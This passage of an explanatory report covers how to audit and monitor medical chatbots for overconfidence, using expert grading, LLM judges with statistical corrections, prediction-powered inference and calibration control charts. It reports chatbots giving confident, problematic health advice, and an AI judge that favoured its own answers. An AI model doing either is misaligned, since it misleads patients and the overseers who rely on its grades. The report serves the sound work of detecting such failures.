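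The results for speech and language pathology show how a benchmark itself can create apparent overconfidence. All ten models, large and small, got between 27% and 35% of these questions right, when guessing would give 25%, yet three of them got more than 92% right in clinical psychology. The questions may be very hard, but a faulty answer key would produce the same pattern by counting right answers as confident errors. An auditor who finds one field with a huge gap should have a specialist check the key before attributing the gap to the model.

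### Open-ended answers

Patients rarely ask multiple-choice questions. *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (*BMJ Open*, April 2026) describes the most widely reported recent audit of free-text answers (summarized in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*). In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues gave Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 prompts each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They called an answer problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm. Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. The chatbots nearly always sounded certain, added few caveats, and refused to answer only twice.

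These figures do not establish an overconfidence gap of nearly 50 points, because an answer can be problematic for being incomplete even if every sentence in it is true, and the audit did not score how confident each answer sounded. Tiller and colleagues also wrote the prompts to push chatbots towards misinformation, which they acknowledge may have inflated the problem rate. The models are also old, and included Gemini 2.0, Llama 3.3 and ChatGPT 3.5 (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*).

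ScienceAlert reports that 32% of answers to open-ended prompts were highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed prompts, which often had a single correct answer. The two groups contained different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Some closed prompts were as simple as "Does 5G cause cancer?", while an open-ended one asked which supplements are best for overall health. The difference still suggests that multiple-choice exams, which contain only closed questions, give too favourable a picture of the answers patients receive.

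### From exams to live use

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI figures quoted in the editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). The exam studies don't measure how overconfident its answers to these people are. An exam question includes all the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, whereas a patient may forget to mention a drug or ask about the wrong symptom. The editorial describes chatbots that reassured people about heartburn without considering their history, a mistake that wouldn't show up in an exam because the questions supply the history.

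The gap between confidence and accuracy could be larger or smaller in real use than on exams. When a question leaves out facts, accuracy should fall, and the tests with no correct option suggest that confidence would not fall as much. But many patients ask routine questions that are easier than those on a licensing exam. The chatbots they use may also search the web and follow instructions that the researchers' prompts did not include.

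Published research offers little help in deciding between these possibilities. *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration. A developer or hospital that wants to know the gap for its own users has to grade a sample of the answers those users received.

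## How can correctness be established when few answers are checked?

The overconfidence gap is the difference between how confident a chatbot's answers sound and how often they are right. A program can score the confidence of every answer in a log, but checking whether an answer was right requires the patient's later medical history, an expert or a second AI system. All three sources can be wrong, and their errors distort the measured gap. If grading errors lower measured accuracy by three percentage points, the chatbot looks three points more overconfident than it is.

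### Waiting for the patient's outcome

Hospital records often eventually show whether a clinical risk model's predictions were right. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) points out that outcomes such as death or a second cancer can take so long to appear that a hospital can't react to a failing model in time. It suggests also checking a nearer outcome, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. A false alarm from this early check does little harm, so the nearer outcome need not meet the standards for a substitute endpoint in a drug trial. Billing codes and laboratory results can also stand in for a diagnosis, but *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns that such substitutes are noisy and can become less reliable over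 time.

Chatbot companies never learn the outcome for most users. If someone at home asks about chest pain and then closes the app, the company doesn't find out whether it was a heart attack. Even with full records, outcomes would be a poor way to grade advice. A patient who is wrongly told that antibiotics cure colds will recover anyway, and good advice can prevent the outcome it warned about. Outcomes are most useful for hospital systems that give a diagnosis later tests can confirm or rule out.

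### Asking experts to grade a sample

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much work expert review takes. The study used questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a clinical question-answering tool, during one week in June 2026. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 American physicians on the researchers' behalf, of whom 214 responded and 149 completed the survey. The physicians compared pairs of answers from four AI systems, and their ratings covered 620 questions from a pool of more than seven million.

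The physicians said which of two answers was better, which is enough to rank the systems. An auditor can't calculate an overconfidence gap from these comparisons, because the better answer may still be wrong. To do that, the auditor needs a separate judgment of whether each answer is correct.

The physicians also disagreed a good deal. The study counted two ratings as agreeing if they were within one step of each other on a five-point scale. By that standard, 74% to 77% of the paired ratings agreed, but random choices would agree 52% of the time. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five qualities rated and 0.09 on the fifth, how easy an answer was to verify. The paper describes the higher figures as moderate to high, but by the usual conventions they are only fair. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*,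 Google's evaluation framework (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), likewise warns that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30% to 40% or more.

Random grading mistakes don't cancel out when most answers are right. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and an expert misgrades 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The expert will mark 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the answers as right, so a perfectly calibrated chatbot would appear overconfident by eight percentage points. Having two experts grade each answer independently, with a third to settle disagreements, reduces this error but at least doubles the work.

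The choice of sample matters too. A simple random sample represents the chatbot's traffic but contains few examples of rare topics. A stratified sample takes a set number from each topic, as Feng and Patel's team did by drawing 100 questions from each of 36 specialties. The auditor then has to weight each topic by its share of the traffic:

accuracy = Σ_h W_h × accuracy_h

where W_h is the share of all answers that belong to topic h. Suppose that 90% of questions are routine and the chatbot gets 90% of them right, while 10% are about drug doses and it gets 60% right. Its true accuracy is 87%. An auditor who grades 250 answers of each kind and forgets the weights will report 75%, and the missing 12 points will look like overconfidence. With the weights, the estimate is correct on average and has a margin of 3.4 points, slightly worse than the 2.9 points from a random 500. In return, the margin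 for drug doses shrinks from about 14 points to 6.

Dolin and colleagues discuss a more selective approach, active labelling, in which a program picks the cases that would be most informative to grade. One common rule, picking the cases the model is least certain about, is bad for auditing overconfidence because it leaves out the confident errors that auditors most need to find. If an auditor does favour some answers, every answer should still have a known chance of selection so that weighting can correct the imbalance.

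Privacy limits what experts can grade. Feng, Patel and colleagues excluded questions that might identify a patient, follow-up questions and questions not in English, and had Claude Opus 4.6 lightly rewrite the rest. The four systems then gave new answers to the rewritten questions, so the physicians never graded an answer that a user had received. Feng and colleagues noted in their 2022 paper that another common privacy measure, randomly shifting the dates in medical records, obscures changes over time. This makes it much harder to find out when a system got worse. A hospital could avoid much of this by having its own clinicians grade the original conversations, but it would find the data hard to share.

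### Correcting an imperfect judge

An LLM judge can grade every answer in the log, and its mistakes are correctable if the auditor knows how often it makes them. Suppose that the judge flags answers it considers wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. The flagged rate then has two parts, the wrong answers that the judge catches and the right answers that it flags by mistake:

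flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate of wrong answers gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges, estimating their sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also graded.

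If the judge flags 12% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.80 = 8.75%

Now suppose the supplier updates the judge and its specificity falls to 0.92, while the chatbot stays the same. For 10,000 answers, the flags change as follows.

| Answers | Number | Flagged at specificity 0.95 | Flagged at specificity 0.92 |
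|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 875 | 744 | 744 |
| Right | 9,125 | 456 | 730 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,200 | 1,474 |

The flagged rate rises from 12% to about 14.7%. An auditor who still assumes a specificity of 0.95 will calculate an error rate of 12.2% and conclude that the overconfidence gap has grown by more than three points.

The judge therefore needs monitoring as well. One simple check is to rerun it on a fixed set of expert-graded answers after every update. The set has to be large. If the share of right answers that the judge wrongly flags rose from about 5% to about 8%, a set with 1,000 right answers would show about 80 false flags instead of about 50, which is easy to notice. A set with 94 right answers would show about eight instead of about five, which could be chance.

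*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from peer reviews were similar. The researchers measured its sensitivity on 70 pairs (61 correct, or 0.871) and its specificity on 94 (91 correct, or 0.968), then used these figures to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. They carried the uncertainty in both figures through to their results and acknowledged that the method assumes both stay constant across all the pairs. With 91 of 94 correct, the 95% range for specificity runs from about 0.91 to 0.99. In the chatbot example, the same 12% flagged rate would correspond to a true rate of 4% at the low end of that range and 13% at the high end.

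### The judge's error rates depend on the model it grades

Rerunning the judge on old answers can't reveal every problem, because the judge may be worse at grading the chatbot's new answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two judges and exam answers from two small models. The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, the denominator was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, and the 95% range for the second figure included zero.

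Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. In one of the biology comparisons, Fiedler found that using the same error rates for both models gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. These were weak judges on hard questions, and the differences were smaller on mathematics. But a hospital that measured its judge's error rates on last year's chatbot can't assume they hold for this year's, so it needs some newly graded answers after each major update.

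### Combining the judge with a checked sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoids assuming that old error rates still hold. The judge grades everything, and experts grade a random sample of current answers that the judge has also graded. The estimate is the judge's mean over all outputs plus the mean difference between the human and judge verdicts in the sample:

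error rate = (1/N) Σ_i judge_i + (1/n) Σ_j (human_j − judge_j)

Each verdict is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. N is the number of answers graded only by the judge, and n is the number in the checked sample. If the judge flags 12% of the log as wrong, and in a sample of 500 it flags 13% while experts find 9.6% wrong, the estimated error rate is 12 + (9.6 − 13) = 8.6%.

This works however biased the judge is, because a random sample has the same average bias as the whole log. If the judge's specificity fell to 0.92, it would flag more answers in both the sample and the rest of the log. The average difference between the experts and the judge would widen from about −3.3 points to −6.0, and the estimate would stay near 8.75%. The method doesn't correct the experts' own mistakes, because it treats their verdicts as the truth.

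A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than it would be without the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the estimate that multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight λ. At λ = 0 the verdicts have no effect, and at λ = 1 the estimate is the formula above. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so the auditor can choose the value that gives the narrowest margin of error.

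The margins below are for the judge in the example, with its original specificity, 500 expert-graded answers and 10,000 others graded only by the judge.

| Method | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Experts' error rate alone | 2.5 |
| Judge's rate, corrected for sensitivity and specificity | 2.7 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 2.2 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ (about 0.6) | 1.8 |

Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity does slightly worse than ignoring the judge, because the correction estimates both rates from the same 500 answers and then divides by 0.80. Its main advantage is that an auditor can measure the two rates once and reuse them for months without new expert grades, but that reuse also makes it risky.

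The best prediction-powered estimate is as precise as about 930 expert grades, so the judge has nearly doubled the value of the sample. That is close to a general limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed that the judge can multiply the effective number of human grades by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They proved that if the judge is no more accurate at grading than the evaluated model is at answering, this factor can't exceed two, however many answers the judge grades. In their experiments, it exceeded two with right-or-wrong verdicts only when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker one. A judge with the relevant guideline in front of it may have an easier task than a chatbot answering from memory, in which case a larger saving is possible.

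Dorner and colleagues also found that high agreement with experts is poor evidence that a judge is useful. If a chatbot is right 91% of the time, a judge that approves everything agrees with the experts on 91% of answers but gives no information about any of them. A report on a judge should therefore give sensitivity and specificity separately. Two researchers who checked 70 verdicts on guideline claims found agreement of about 90%. This is encouraging, but for the same reason it is weak evidence of how the judge would perform on a rare kind of error.

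### When judge and chatbot make the same mistakes

The judges that Kim and colleagues studied approved wrong answers that they would have given too. They also scored models more accurate than themselves too low, because they couldn't recognise right answers to questions they got wrong. If a hospital upgrades its chatbot but keeps an old judge, the judge may miss some of the improvement and make the new chatbot look overconfident. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates separately for each pair of judge and model.

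When leading models act as judges, they share more of their errors than small open models do. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of general answers, asking each model to pick the better answer in each pair. The three were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding weaker open models to a panel of leading ones made the errors more independent, but the majority vote of the three leading models alone was still more accurate.

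Even a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary LLM judges with Jev and one other probability-only model. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even when they used more reasoning. If judges and chatbots share confident errors in the same way, a judge's sensitivity will be lowest on the answers that cause overconfidence. An auditor should therefore measure sensitivity separately for high-confidence answers, or make sure the checked sample contains enough of them.

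Feng, Patel and colleagues tested AI judges directly on medical questions by having GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 make the same blinded comparisons of OpenEvidence and its rivals as the physicians. The models mostly agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but not on the order of the others. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, averaged 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three gave −0.07. These figures are rough because a ranking of four systems has only six pairs to compare, and the researchers gave the judges no special tuning. The results are still a good reason to check an off-the-shelf judge against experts before using it on medical answers.

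### Why the model's own confidence can't replace the grades

Some methods promise to estimate accuracy with no new grades at all. The simplest takes the model's average confidence as its estimated accuracy. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, note that this is too optimistic when a model is overconfident. For measuring overconfidence it is useless, because the estimated gap is always

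mean confidence − estimated accuracy = mean confidence − mean confidence = 0

A more careful approach first uses older graded data to adjust the confidence scores. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old answers above it equals the model's accuracy on those answers. They then estimate the model's accuracy on new answers as the share above the same threshold. On image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

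It can still fail badly on a chatbot. Suppose 80% of the old answers were right and 80% had a confidence above 0.88, so the threshold is set at 0.88. An update then adds five points to every stated confidence without changing any answers. Every answer that used to score above 0.83 now passes the threshold. If that is 90% of answers, the estimated accuracy rises to 90%. The estimated gap between confidence and accuracy therefore shrinks by five points, when the true gap has grown by five.

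Garg and colleagues proved that no method can determine accuracy on new, ungraded data without assumptions about how the data have changed. For example, if medical guidance changes a recommended dose overnight, the chatbot's log may show the same questions, answers and stated confidence as the day before, even though some of those answers are now wrong.

These methods work better when the relation between confidence and accuracy stays the same after the change. Li and colleagues tested their method on images, mostly with changes such as a different scanner, and report that it cut the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks. People monitoring a chatbot could at most use a label-free estimate to help choose which topics to grade first. If experts then find a much lower accuracy than the estimate, the difference is evidence that calibration has changed.

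### Deciding how many grades are enough

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have stated error rates. The auditor first chooses τ, the largest fall in performance that is acceptable, and then tests

H₀: old accuracy − new accuracy ≤ τ, against H₁: old accuracy − new accuracy > τ

The auditor also sets the chances of a false alarm and of missing a real decline. A variant compares the new accuracy with a fixed minimum instead of with the old accuracy.

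These choices are useful in practice mainly because they determine how many grades the auditor needs. Suppose accuracy was 90% before the change, a fall of two points is acceptable, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The auditor would then need about 1,500 expert-graded answers from before the change and 1,500 from after it. If the judge from the earlier example graded 10,000 more answers in each period, prediction-powered inference would reduce each number to roughly 700.

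To measure overconfidence, the auditor can run the same test on the gap between confidence and accuracy instead of on accuracy alone, since a chatbot that becomes less accurate and correspondingly less confident has not become more overconfident. Dolin and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not run an experiment. They list the shortage of labels as an unsolved problem and deliberately exclude language models, because their framework does not yet cover varying outputs and hallucinations. The logic of the test still applies to language models once each answer has a grade, but getting those grades is harder than running the test.

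Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, nearly all of them Google employees, propose dividing the checking between LLM judges and human experts. The judges, which they call autoraters, apply a written rubric to large numbers of answers. A judge should preferably come from a different model family than the chatbot, and experts should compare its verdicts with their own. Experts also handle complex cases and topics on which doctors disagree, and try to provoke unsafe answers. To save experts' time, several automated checks can clear low-risk answers and send only doubtful ones to clinicians.

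The framework includes no measurements of how well this works, and the last step could hide overconfidence. In the earlier example, the judge would send 1,200 of 10,000 answers to clinicians, who would find 744 errors. The other 131 errors would be among the 8,800 answers they don't read. If the judge's sensitivity then fell from 0.85 to 0.60, the clinicians would find only 525 errors, and the chatbot would appear to have improved. To prevent this, clinicians also need to grade a random sample of the answers the judge clears. A sample of 500 would normally contain about seven errors, but about 19 after the fall in sensitivity.

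## Which control charts detect a loss of calibration?

A chatbot's measured overconfidence gap will vary from week to week even if the chatbot stays the same, because each graded sample contains different answers. An auditor who investigated every rise would mostly be investigating random variation, but waiting for an obvious rise could mean missing months of overconfidence. Control charts help the auditor decide when to investigate by plotting a statistic over time and signaling when it crosses a limit.

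*Statistical Process Control*, a book on these charts in healthcare, distinguishes common-cause variation, which is inherent in a process, from special-cause variation, which comes from outside it. Chance differences between weekly samples are common-cause variation, while a shift caused by a model update is special-cause variation.

Factories used control charts first, then hospitals. Feng and colleagues argued in 2022 that hospitals should also apply them to clinical AI, and should set up dedicated units to do it. They simulated a system that forecasts low blood pressure and, from the 30th patient on, changed how its inputs related to patients' later blood pressure. A chart of the forecast errors signalled the change at the 35th patient. This was one simulated run with a fairly large change, so real delays may be much longer.

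### A weekly chart of overclaiming

The simplest chart for a rate is the p-chart, which plots the share of cases with some fault in each period. Suppose that an auditor checks 400 answers a week and that 6% of them normally overclaim. The usual upper limit is three standard errors above the baseline rate p:

limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.06 + 3 × √(0.06 × 0.94/400) = 0.096

The chart therefore signals in any week with at least 39 overclaiming answers, when 24 would be normal. If the true rate stays at 6%, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 456 weeks, or nearly nine years.

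Suppose an update raises the true rate to 8%. The expected count is 32 a week, still well below the limit, and the chance of reaching 39 in a given week is about 12%, so the chart takes eight or nine weeks on average to signal. It would detect a rise to 10% in less than two weeks on average.

If the auditor lowered the limit to two standard errors, the chart would find the rise to 8% in under three weeks on average, but it would also give a false alarm about every 37 weeks. Every control chart involves this trade-off. Statisticians describe it with two average run lengths. The one for an unchanged process should be long, and the one for a changed process should be short.

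The p-chart is slow to find small changes because it tests each week separately. Four weeks in a row at 8% are much stronger evidence of a change than one, but the basic chart gives no signal because each week is within its limits. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) adds rules that partly fix this. Its p-chart also signals if two of three consecutive points lie more than two standard errors from the baseline, or if eight consecutive points fall on the same side of it.

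### Adding up the evidence

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a more thorough solution in 1954, the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. Each new case raises a running total if it is more likely under a worse rate that the auditor wants to detect than under the baseline rate, and lowers the total if it is less likely. For a rise in overclaiming from 6% to 8%, an overclaiming answer adds log(0.08/0.06) = 0.288 and any other answer subtracts 0.0215. With the alarm limit set to give the same nine years between false alarms, the average delay in detecting the rise is about four weeks by a standard approximation, half that of the p-chart.

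Patients differ far more than machine parts do, so a control chart for surgery needs to account for each patient's risk. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) studied 6,994 heart operations at one British centre. They estimated that the risk of death within 30 days ranged from 2.5% for the healthiest patients to 86% for the sickest, and they used each patient's estimated risk to score the outcome. In a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, a death added 0.67 if the patient was in the lowest-risk group but only 0.26 if the patient was much sicker.

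Without the risk adjustment, the charts signalled that trainee surgeons were unusually good and that one experienced surgeon was unusually bad. Both signals disappeared once the scores reflected risk, because the trainees had easier cases and the experienced surgeon had harder ones.

Steiner and colleagues set the limit to give about one false alarm every 9,600 patients. Their chart then needed 215 patients on average to detect doubled odds of death, while a CUSUM of observed minus expected deaths needed 485.

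The CUSUM's other important feature is that its total can't fall below zero. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compare it with a popular plot of expected minus observed deaths with no such floor. A surgeon with a long run of good results builds up credit on that plot, and later deaths must use up the credit before the plot signals. In one of their simulations, the expected death rate was 10% and patients 94 to 99 all died. At the 100th patient, every CUSUM was above its limit, compared with 32% of the plots without a floor. On a plot without a floor, a chatbot's year of good performance could likewise hide the damage from a later bad update.

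### The calibration CUSUM

For a chatbot, stated confidence can replace the surgical risk score, since an answer given at 90% confidence has a stated 10% risk of being wrong. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) extends the surgical chart into one designed for calibration. The new chart requires only the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so a hospital could use it on a commercial model without access to the model's internals.

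The method starts by describing how calibration might fail. If p is the stated confidence, the true chance of a right answer may be

g(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

This looks complicated, but on the log-odds scale it is a straight line:

logit g(p) = log δ + γ × logit p

So log δ is the calibration intercept and γ the calibration slope, both familiar from clinical risk models. If δ and γ are both 1, the system is calibrated. The auditor picks other values that represent a loss of calibration worth detecting. Halving the odds of a right answer (δ = 1/2) and halving the slope (γ = 1/2) have these effects:

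| Stated confidence | True accuracy if δ = 1/2 | True accuracy if γ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 81.3% |
| 90% | 81.8% | 75.0% |
| 80% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 60% | 42.9% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 17.6% | 39.6% |

A δ below 1 means overconfidence at every level. A γ below 1 means that the stated probabilities are too extreme, which is overconfidence above 50% and underconfidence below it. A chatbot that rarely states less than 50% will therefore look overconfident in both cases. Values above 1 mean the reverse. (If p is a patient's risk of disease, δ below 1 means instead that the model overestimates risk.)

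For each graded answer, the chart then compares two explanations of the result:

W = log(probability of the result if miscalibrated / probability of the result if calibrated)

For an answer given at 90% confidence, a chart designed to detect halved odds uses alternative odds of 4.5 instead of 9, so the alternative probability of a right answer is 4.5/5.5 = 0.818. A right answer scores log(0.818/0.9) = −0.095, and a wrong one scores log(0.182/0.1) = +0.60, so one wrong answer cancels out about six right ones. If several answers arrive at the same time point, W for that point is the sum of their scores.

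The chart adds each W to a running total that can't fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + W_t)

At 90% confidence, S tends to rise if accuracy is below about 86% and to fall back towards zero if it is higher.

### Limits that move with the answers

A fixed limit would give uneven protection, because a run of answers at 60% confidence makes S vary more than a run at 98%. Franck and colleagues instead compute a new limit at every time point by simulation:

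1. A program takes the current stated confidences and draws 5,000 sets of imaginary results from them, as if the system were calibrated.
2. It computes W for each set and adds it to a total picked at random from the simulated totals that stayed below the previous limit. Negative totals become zero.
3. It sets the new limit at the value that a chosen share of these totals exceed, such as 0.5%.

If the system is calibrated and the chart has not yet signalled, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.5% at each time point, whatever the mix of confidence levels. That is one false alarm every 200 points on average.

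The simulations came close to this target. When the predictions were calibrated, the charts took between 205 and 234 time points on average to give a false alarm. When Franck and colleagues halved the odds, the charts took an average of about 38 points to detect the change with one case per point and 19 with three. Using three cases per point required more cases in total, about 56 instead of 38.

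Individual charts vary widely around these averages. With one case per point, a tenth of the charts took at least 76 points to detect the halved odds. False alarms are just as irregular. In the same setting, about a tenth of them came within roughly the first 40 points, so an early signal from a new chart does not necessarily mean that the auditor has set it up badly.

Franck and colleagues also tried the chart on a real image classifier, which they trained to tell vehicles from animals. They left out every picture of a bird or an aeroplane, recalibrated the classifier's scores on 2,500 further images, and started the chart. It gave no signal for the first 3,500 images. After that, half of the images were of birds or aeroplanes, and the chart signalled on the 33rd image after the change. The chart's limit was strict, with a false-alarm chance of one in 100,000 per image.

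The change was abrupt and affected half of the classifier's cases, so it was about as easy to detect as a change can be. The chart would have taken longer to signal if new kinds of image had appeared only occasionally.

The choice of δ and γ also mattered. Franck and colleagues ran four charts on the same images. The charts for δ = 2 and γ = 1/2 signalled, but those for δ = 1/2 and γ = 2 never did. An auditor who ran only a chart for falling odds would have seen no problem. For a chatbot, it makes sense to run at least the two overconfidence charts, with slightly stricter limits to avoid doubling the false alarms.

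### Fewer false alarms cost little delay

A false-alarm chance of 0.5% per point is too high if each point is one answer, because an auditor who grades 500 answers a week would get two or three false alarms every week. A CUSUM can have a much stricter limit without becoming much slower. S climbs steadily while the chatbot is overconfident, so raising the limit adds only a proportional delay. If the chatbot is calibrated, S keeps drifting back down and can reach the limit only by chance, which becomes exponentially less likely as the limit rises.

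For a chatbot that states 90% confidence in every answer, and a chart with a fixed limit, the standard approximation gives these figures for detecting halved odds:

| Average answers between false alarms | Average answers to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 82% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 150 |
| 100,000 | 220 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 |

Each tenfold reduction in false alarms delays detection by only about 75 more graded answers. At 500 graded answers a week, the third row would mean a false alarm about every four years and a delay of about three days. These figures assume correct grades, and an LLM judge's errors would increase both false alarms and delay.

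Smaller gaps take longer to detect. If accuracy at 90% confidence falls only to 87%, the chart designed to detect a halving of the odds needs roughly 800 answers when its false alarms are 10,000 answers apart. A chart designed for that three-point gap needs roughly 600. Neuburger and colleagues likewise found that a CUSUM works best when the actual change matches the one it was designed for, but that it still performs better than the other charts when the match is poor.

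*Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) tests a CUSUM on an AI that looks for breast cancer in scans. The CUSUM tracked the share of scans that the AI called negative, which can be calculated without knowing who had cancer. It detected a large change, 1.5 times the share's standard deviation, in about five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. A hospital could chart a chatbot's average confidence in the same way, without any grading, and would quickly notice an update that made the chatbot sound surer. It would still need grades to find out whether the added confidence was justified. AIM-CU, a tool that Prathapan presented with colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, calculates the chart's settings from an acceptable false-alarm rate and estimates the resulting detection delay.

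### High confidence makes overconfidence harder to find

In their simulations, Franck and colleagues drew the stated probabilities evenly from 0 to 1. Language models behave differently. The nine that Bentegeac and colleagues tested rarely stated less than 80%, and GPT-6 Sol averaged 97% on licensing-style questions. Each graded answer is less informative at such high levels, because errors are rare even after the odds have halved. These are the average delays with a false alarm every 10,000 answers:

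| Stated confidence | Accuracy after the odds halve | Average answers to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66.7% | 105 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 150 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 230 |
| 98% | 96.1% | 430 |

The chart takes four times as long to detect a loss of calibration at 98% confidence as at 80%. At 98%, accuracy falls by only about two points, but this nearly doubles the number of wrong answers.

A narrow range of confidence also makes it hard to tell what kind of miscalibration the chatbot has. At 80% confidence, δ = 1/2 and γ = 1/2 predict the same accuracy. If nearly all answers fall between 80% and 95%, both charts may signal and leave the auditor unsure whether the chatbot is too confident everywhere or only too extreme. The difference matters little for raising an alarm, but the auditor needs to know it to choose a correction.

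### The chart needs a sound baseline

The calibration CUSUM tests whether a system is calibrated, not whether it is as well calibrated as it was last month. A chatbot that was overconfident from the start would set off the chart almost immediately, and the auditor would learn nothing about later changes. This happened with the image classifier, whose chart of raw scores climbed without stopping. Franck and colleagues estimated that γ was 0.17 and δ was 0.89 for these scores, so a raw score of 99% corresponded to a true probability of only about 66%.

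The auditor first recalibrates the chatbot's stated confidences by estimating δ and γ from a graded sample, then runs the chart on the converted values. If the chatbot was initially right 85% of the time when it stated 90% confidence, the chart treats each later 90% as 85%. If an update then raises every stated confidence without changing the answers, the converted values rise but accuracy doesn't, so the chart will signal. The original five-point gap still affects users, so the auditor has to report it separately.

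An error in the baseline can make the chart unreliable. If the auditor believes accuracy is 90% when it is 88%, an error within the 2.6-point margin for a sample of 500, a chart designed to give a false alarm every 10,000 answers will give one about every 1,600, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Neuburger and colleagues assumed a known baseline in their comparisons and acknowledge that clinical teams often don't have one. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes a CUSUM for hospital risk models that allows for an estimated baseline. It also addresses a problem specific to such models: doctors treat the patients a model flags and so prevent some of the outcomes it predicted. Feng and colleagues point out that this makes a more effective model appear to deteriorate faster.

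A baseline period can also contain the fault the auditor is looking for. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), three fairly small models each answered 100 questions in a row about changing budgets, stocks and schedules. When the models could see the whole conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions didn't get harder. Şenol had planned to set the charts' limits using the conversations that stayed equally difficult, but accuracy collapsed in those too, so most of the accuracy charts had no setting that kept false alarms below 5%.

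In Şenol's simulations, when accuracy started at 80%, a single 100-turn conversation was enough to reliably detect only a fall of about 50 points. Pooling 18 conversations made a 10-point fall detectable. The experiment measured accuracy on puzzles rather than calibration on health questions, but the need to pool conversations comes from sample size, so it applies equally to both.

All of these charts also rely on results being independent of one another once confidence is taken into account. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language model outputs may depend on what came before. Repeated questions are a more obvious problem. In Steiner and Woodall's simulation with a 10% death rate, the limit was 3.4, and six deaths in a row exceeded it. A wrong answer at 90% confidence has the same score as one of those deaths, so six users who received the same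 wrong answer could set off a chart with that limit. That alarm may be useful, but it would be evidence of one bad answer, not of systemic overconfidence. Grading each distinct question only once reduces the problem.

### Moving windows and weighted averages

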